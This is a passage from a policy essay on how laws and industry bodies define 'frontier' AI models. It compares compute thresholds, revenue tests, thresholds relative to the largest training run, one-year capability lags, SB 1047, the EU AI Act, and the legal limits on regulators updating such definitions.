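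David Sacks objected to the lower number. He had been President Trump's AI czar but no longer held that title by September 2026, according to the headline of Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him that month as a top Trump adviser on AI. In October, after Anthropic had circulated a draft bill in Congress, Sacks asked on X whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models were at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Large companies could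 afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the rule might protect them from competition.

Sacks's figure and Anthropic's disclosure four days later could both be true, though they appear to conflict. Anthropic described only most of its own releases from one year, and it does not know its competitors' figures. Some of their models may well have taken 10²⁷ FLOP. Even Anthropic's strongest models may be above 10²⁶. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" need not include the Mythos and Fable models, and suggested 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the first version of Fable 5. That is an outsider's guess, and Nesov's earlier estimate for a smaller Claude model turned out too high.

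A model does not need anything like 10²⁷ FLOP to be at the frontier. Some models at the frontier in 2026 used less than 10²⁶, and for them Anthropic's proposed line is less than ten times too low, if it is too low at all. Sacks also treated a gap in compute as a gap in ability. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer using 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 could match a 10²⁶ run from about September 2025. Such a model might be well behind the leaders and still be as capable as models that worried regulators a year earlier. Under the argument against ranking, whether it needs supervision depends on what it can do, which Sacks's comparison with the leaders does not measure.

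Sacks's worry about start-ups is more reasonable if compute is the only test. DeepSeek's run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP cost about $6 million, so at the same price a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost less than $20 million, which many young companies can raise. The price will also keep falling. But Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both thresholds would have no duties under the proposal, even if it trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP.

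The October draft is probably similar, because Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, describes it as a translation of the framework's ideas into legislative language (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). If the draft has the same financial conditions, Sacks's "eventually" can only refer to companies that have grown large, and a firm with half a billion dollars in AI revenue can afford to test its models. The EU's threshold has no such condition, so the objection applies better to it.

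Anthropic has become more lenient about revenue and stricter about compute. Its earlier proposal, *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, gave $100 million as an example of a suitable revenue cutoff. The two changes make sense together. Heim and Koessler expected a compute threshold both to identify risky models and to spare small firms, but a threshold high enough to spare small firms now misses risky models. Once a revenue test protects small firms, lawmakers can lower the compute threshold to where they think the danger begins.

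The drawback of Anthropic's June proposal is that it would exempt dangerous models from companies that are small or spend little. A laboratory with thirty employees could train a very capable model cheaply, release its weights and earn almost nothing from it. The laboratory would then have no duties, whatever the model could do. This gap is narrow while only rich companies can build such models, but every gain in efficiency widens it. The framework concedes that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense.

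## Definitions that are updated by rule

Once a fixed compute threshold is out of date, it stays that way until lawmakers notice and amend it. Some definitions avoid this by including a rule for updating the threshold. The rule can tie it to the largest training run so far, to the best model of a year earlier, or to what developers could build in a named year. The rule can also assign a regulator to reset the threshold.

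### Distance from the largest training run

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, compared fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which are set relative to the compute of the largest training run to date. For example, a regulator might identify the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute would have extra reporting duties.

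To forecast how many models each kind of threshold would cover, Kumar and Manning projected the world's supply of compute for AI, which they expected to grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes in the proportions they found in Epoch AI's data for 2017 to 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions.

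"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and between 45 and 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP, with a median of 81. These are 90% intervals, and the medians are probably low because Epoch AI's data leave out less notable models. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run barely changes, with a median forecast of 14 to 16 in each year from 2025 to 2028, so a regulator could plan its staffing around that number.

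Much of this steadiness comes from the method. Kumar and Manning assumed that the division of compute among sizes, measured relative to the largest model, stays the same from year to year. In their central case, models ten times as large receive ten times as much compute in total. If the largest run takes a share *s* of the year's training compute, it follows that

models within a factor of ten of the largest ≈ ln(10) ÷ *s* ≈ 2.3 ÷ *s*.

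The formula does not include total compute, so growth in spending cannot change the count. A share of 16%, about the middle of the range used, gives 14 or 15 models, while 50% gives 5 and 5% gives 46. The real count has been less steady than the median forecast, at 7 models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, but any fixed threshold would have produced a much larger change.

The rule is weak because it compares models by training compute, and some developers get far more ability from the same compute than others. If the largest run is 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly where David Sacks put the leading models in November 2026, the line is 10²⁶, and some of Anthropic's leading models of that year fall below it. One company could also raise the line for everyone with a single huge run, even if the resulting model was mediocre. If that run used 10²⁸ FLOP, every competitor below 10²⁷ would drop out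 of the category.

In Kumar and Manning's view, whether a steady count makes the rule better depends on whether a model's risk comes from the absolute amount of compute behind it or from its position relative to the frontier. The two sides of the moving-target argument disagree about this.

### A lag of one year

Another option is to compare a model's abilities with those of models from a year ago. The Frontier Model Forum replaced its 2023 definition with one of this kind. According to its *Our mission*, a company can qualify for membership with a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum deliberately made the definition broader than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute.

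In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar interval to identify which developers should undergo outside audits. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art". They recommend a basic level of audit for all developers of these systems and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the lead.

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows how much depends on what "a year behind" means. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174 and said the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On that trend, a model one year behind would score about 160.

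The record in November 2025 was well below 160. In Epoch AI's table from the summer of 2026, it stood at 150.3 until 18 November, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1. The best score therefore rose by about 21 points in the following year, one and a half times the trend rate.

The table runs to early August 2026. Four of its models score above 160, all from OpenAI or Anthropic. Another 21 score between 153.1 and 160, including xAI's Grok 4.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The definition covers only the top four models, from two companies, if "a year behind" refers to the trend, but all 25 if it refers to the actual record. The Forum's wording clearly refers to the record, because it compares a model with particular older models. Brundage and colleagues' wording allows either reading, though the record is easier to look up.

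Because the models that set the Forum's line are already a year old, anyone can work out in advance where it will go. If "widely deployed" dates from release, the scores in Epoch AI's table give this schedule:

| From | Best model deployed for 12 months | Score to beat |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2026 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 |
| 11 December 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
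| 5 February 2027 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 |
| 5 March 2027 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 |
| 23 April 2027 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |

The Forum's definition solves several problems with the UK's wording. A developer planning a model knows what score the model has to beat, and models that rivals keep secret do not affect the threshold. A leading model also cannot lose its status within weeks of release. Gemini 3 Pro held the record for only 23 days, but it remains a frontier model until 11 December 2026, when a better model will have been out for a year.

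The schedule can change, however, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results come in, which can alter even an old model's score. In an earlier Epoch AI table, GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. In the later one, GPT-5.2 is ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. Whether GPT-5.2 "outperforms" Gemini 3 Pro, and so counts as frontier AI in early December 2026, therefore depends on which table one uses. Such changes may also explain part of the 21-point rise. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, but the newsletter that announced the 174 gave it 169. A law would have to specify one edition of one index, or at least who decides which to use.

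The index also does not show what a model can do in practice. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two models at the top of the index in November 2026 both fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee when the group tried them on its own work.

The main objection to a lag is that it delays the moving-target problem without solving it. Gemini 3 Pro will lose its status on 11 December regardless of what anyone has learned about its dangers. A year makes most sense as a guess at how long regulators need to understand a new model, and a law could instead base the definition directly on their understanding. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, describes definitions with an "epistemic element", under which a model leaves the category once regulators are familiar enough with its abilities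 and risks. American chemicals law already works this way. It restricts any "new" substance, meaning any not on a list kept by the Environmental Protection Agency. But it is hard to decide when a regulator knows enough about a model if people keep finding new uses for it.

### Ability tied to a named year

California's legislature considered a fixed capability threshold in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model whose training compute made it reasonable to expect "similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024".

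The bill's threshold was a fixed level of ability, the level that 10²⁶ operations could produce with the methods of 2024. Better methods reduce the compute a developer needs to reach that level, so the bill would have covered more models every year. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, 10²⁶ operations in 2024 correspond to about 3 × 10²⁴ in 2026, slightly less than DeepSeek used for V3. By 2028 the figure would be under 10²³.

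A regulator would have struggled to say what level of performance the bill's standard of comparison required because, by Epoch AI's estimates, no model released in 2024 was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The nearest real example is Grok-3, from early 2025, which scores 139.1 in Epoch AI's table. DeepSeek's R1 scores 139.7, although DeepSeek trained its base model with about a thirtieth of 10²⁶ operations. Every 2026 model in the table scores above 142, including Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has fewer than a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

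With Grok-3 as the standard, the bill would now cover almost every serious new model. As with any fixed threshold, such broad coverage is a fault only if models at that level are harmless. The bill's drafters had no evidence either way, because in 2024 they were guessing about models that nobody had built.

Critics said the bill would stifle innovation, and after several amendments the final version replaced the capability test with a cost test. A model was covered only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the May version guarded against missing capable models trained with little compute, while the final version guarded against including cheap models trained with a lot. The change reversed the effect of time on the bill's coverage, because as compute got cheaper, a growing number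 of large models would have fallen below the cost threshold. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million threshold.

### A general standard that regulators update

The EU's AI Act combines a comparison much like the UK's with a compute threshold that officials can change. A general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP creates only a presumption that a model has them. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as its parameters, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

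Article 3(64) has the same ambiguity as the UK's "today's", because it does not specify when the models must be the most advanced. Heim and Koessler read it as referring to whichever models are at or above the frontier at any given time. They argue that legislators who meant the frontier on a particular date, such as the day the Act came into force, would have named the date for legal certainty. The argument is persuasive, since California's senators did name a date when they wrote "in 2024".

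If Heim and Koessler are right, the Commission has to keep adjusting the compute threshold to match the frontier. Article 51(3) allows this for reasons that include better algorithms and more efficient hardware, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed models at the frontier between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the compute behind the largest models was growing about fourfold a year. Raising the threshold at the same rate would have put it at 1.6 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026, too high to cover many of that year's Claude models. In August 2026 the threshold was still 10²⁵. Leaving it there was probably better than raising it, but it also shows that a power to update a definition may go unused.

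Developers above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption. According to Heim and Koessler, they must show that their model does not pose systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* describes the test as showing that a model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. Only the risk test avoids the moving-target problem. Under the capability test, a developer whose model has fallen behind can easily prove that it is inferior, even though the model may be no safer than when it was released.

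California's SB 53 gives officials less power. It requires a yearly reassessment of its definition, but changing the 10²⁶ figure would take another act of the legislature.

Michelle Lopes Maldonado, who wrote the Center for Data Innovation's article in August 2026, wants Congress to go further than either. She proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks these laws address. The federal body would consult companies and update the definition regularly through a set process. A federal definition would also keep state laws from diverging.

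Basing the definition on dangerous capabilities is the right aim, because it makes a model's status depend on what it can do. But Maldonado also wants to keep the category to a "relatively small number of models", and the two goals will eventually conflict. Once a dozen companies can build a model that helps with biological weapons, a definition based on that ability has to cover all of those models. If an agency raised the threshold to keep the number small, it would be ranking models again. A definition based on capabilities alone also comes too late for any duty that should apply during training, so lawmakers would still need to use compute or a forecast of capabilities at that stage.

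### Legal limits on updating

A company has to be able to tell whether a law applies to it. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that a law that left the term undefined would be "unacceptably uncertain" in scope, leading some companies to do too much out of caution and others to do too little and face punishment. A definition that changes over time can meet this requirement if companies can find out in advance where the line will be. The Forum's rule meets it fairly well, provided the law names a benchmark. A threshold tied to the largest training run meets it poorly unless a regulator collects and publishes the compute used, which companies usually keep secret.

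Updating also takes time. Amending a statute is harder than changing a regulation, which is why legislators often leave the details to an agency. But American agencies normally have to publish a proposed change, invite comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. The White House's review of important regulations typically adds several more months. If the process takes 18 months and training methods improve sixfold a year, the compute needed for a given ability will have fallen about fifteenfold by the end. Congress can set deadlines or shorten the procedure, and agencies can skip parts of it for "good cause". The Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule on chip sales to China.

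American courts have also made it riskier for agencies to redefine terms. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that "small electric motor" in an energy law included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The department won because, under a doctrine called *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended that doctrine. A court would now decide for itself which reading is better, unless Congress has clearly given the agency the power to define the term.

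Congress could give an agency the power to update the definition of "frontier model", but a very broad grant carries risks. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court first named in 2022, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In a hypothetical from the Institute for Law and AI, an agency has regulated frontier models for ten years through a regularly updated compute threshold. Developers then find a way to build leading models with little compute, and the agency adds a capability test to cover them. A court might strike down the new test, even if the law had told the agency to update its technical conditions as needed. Part of this scenario has already happened with Anthropic's low-compute models of 2026.

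Congress could reduce these risks by putting the formula in the statute. If it enacted a one-year lag, the line would move without new regulation, and an agency would only have to publish it. But Congress would then have to choose the benchmark too, and benchmarks go out of date. In the 1990s, American export controls defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The Clinton administration raised the number repeatedly as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best".
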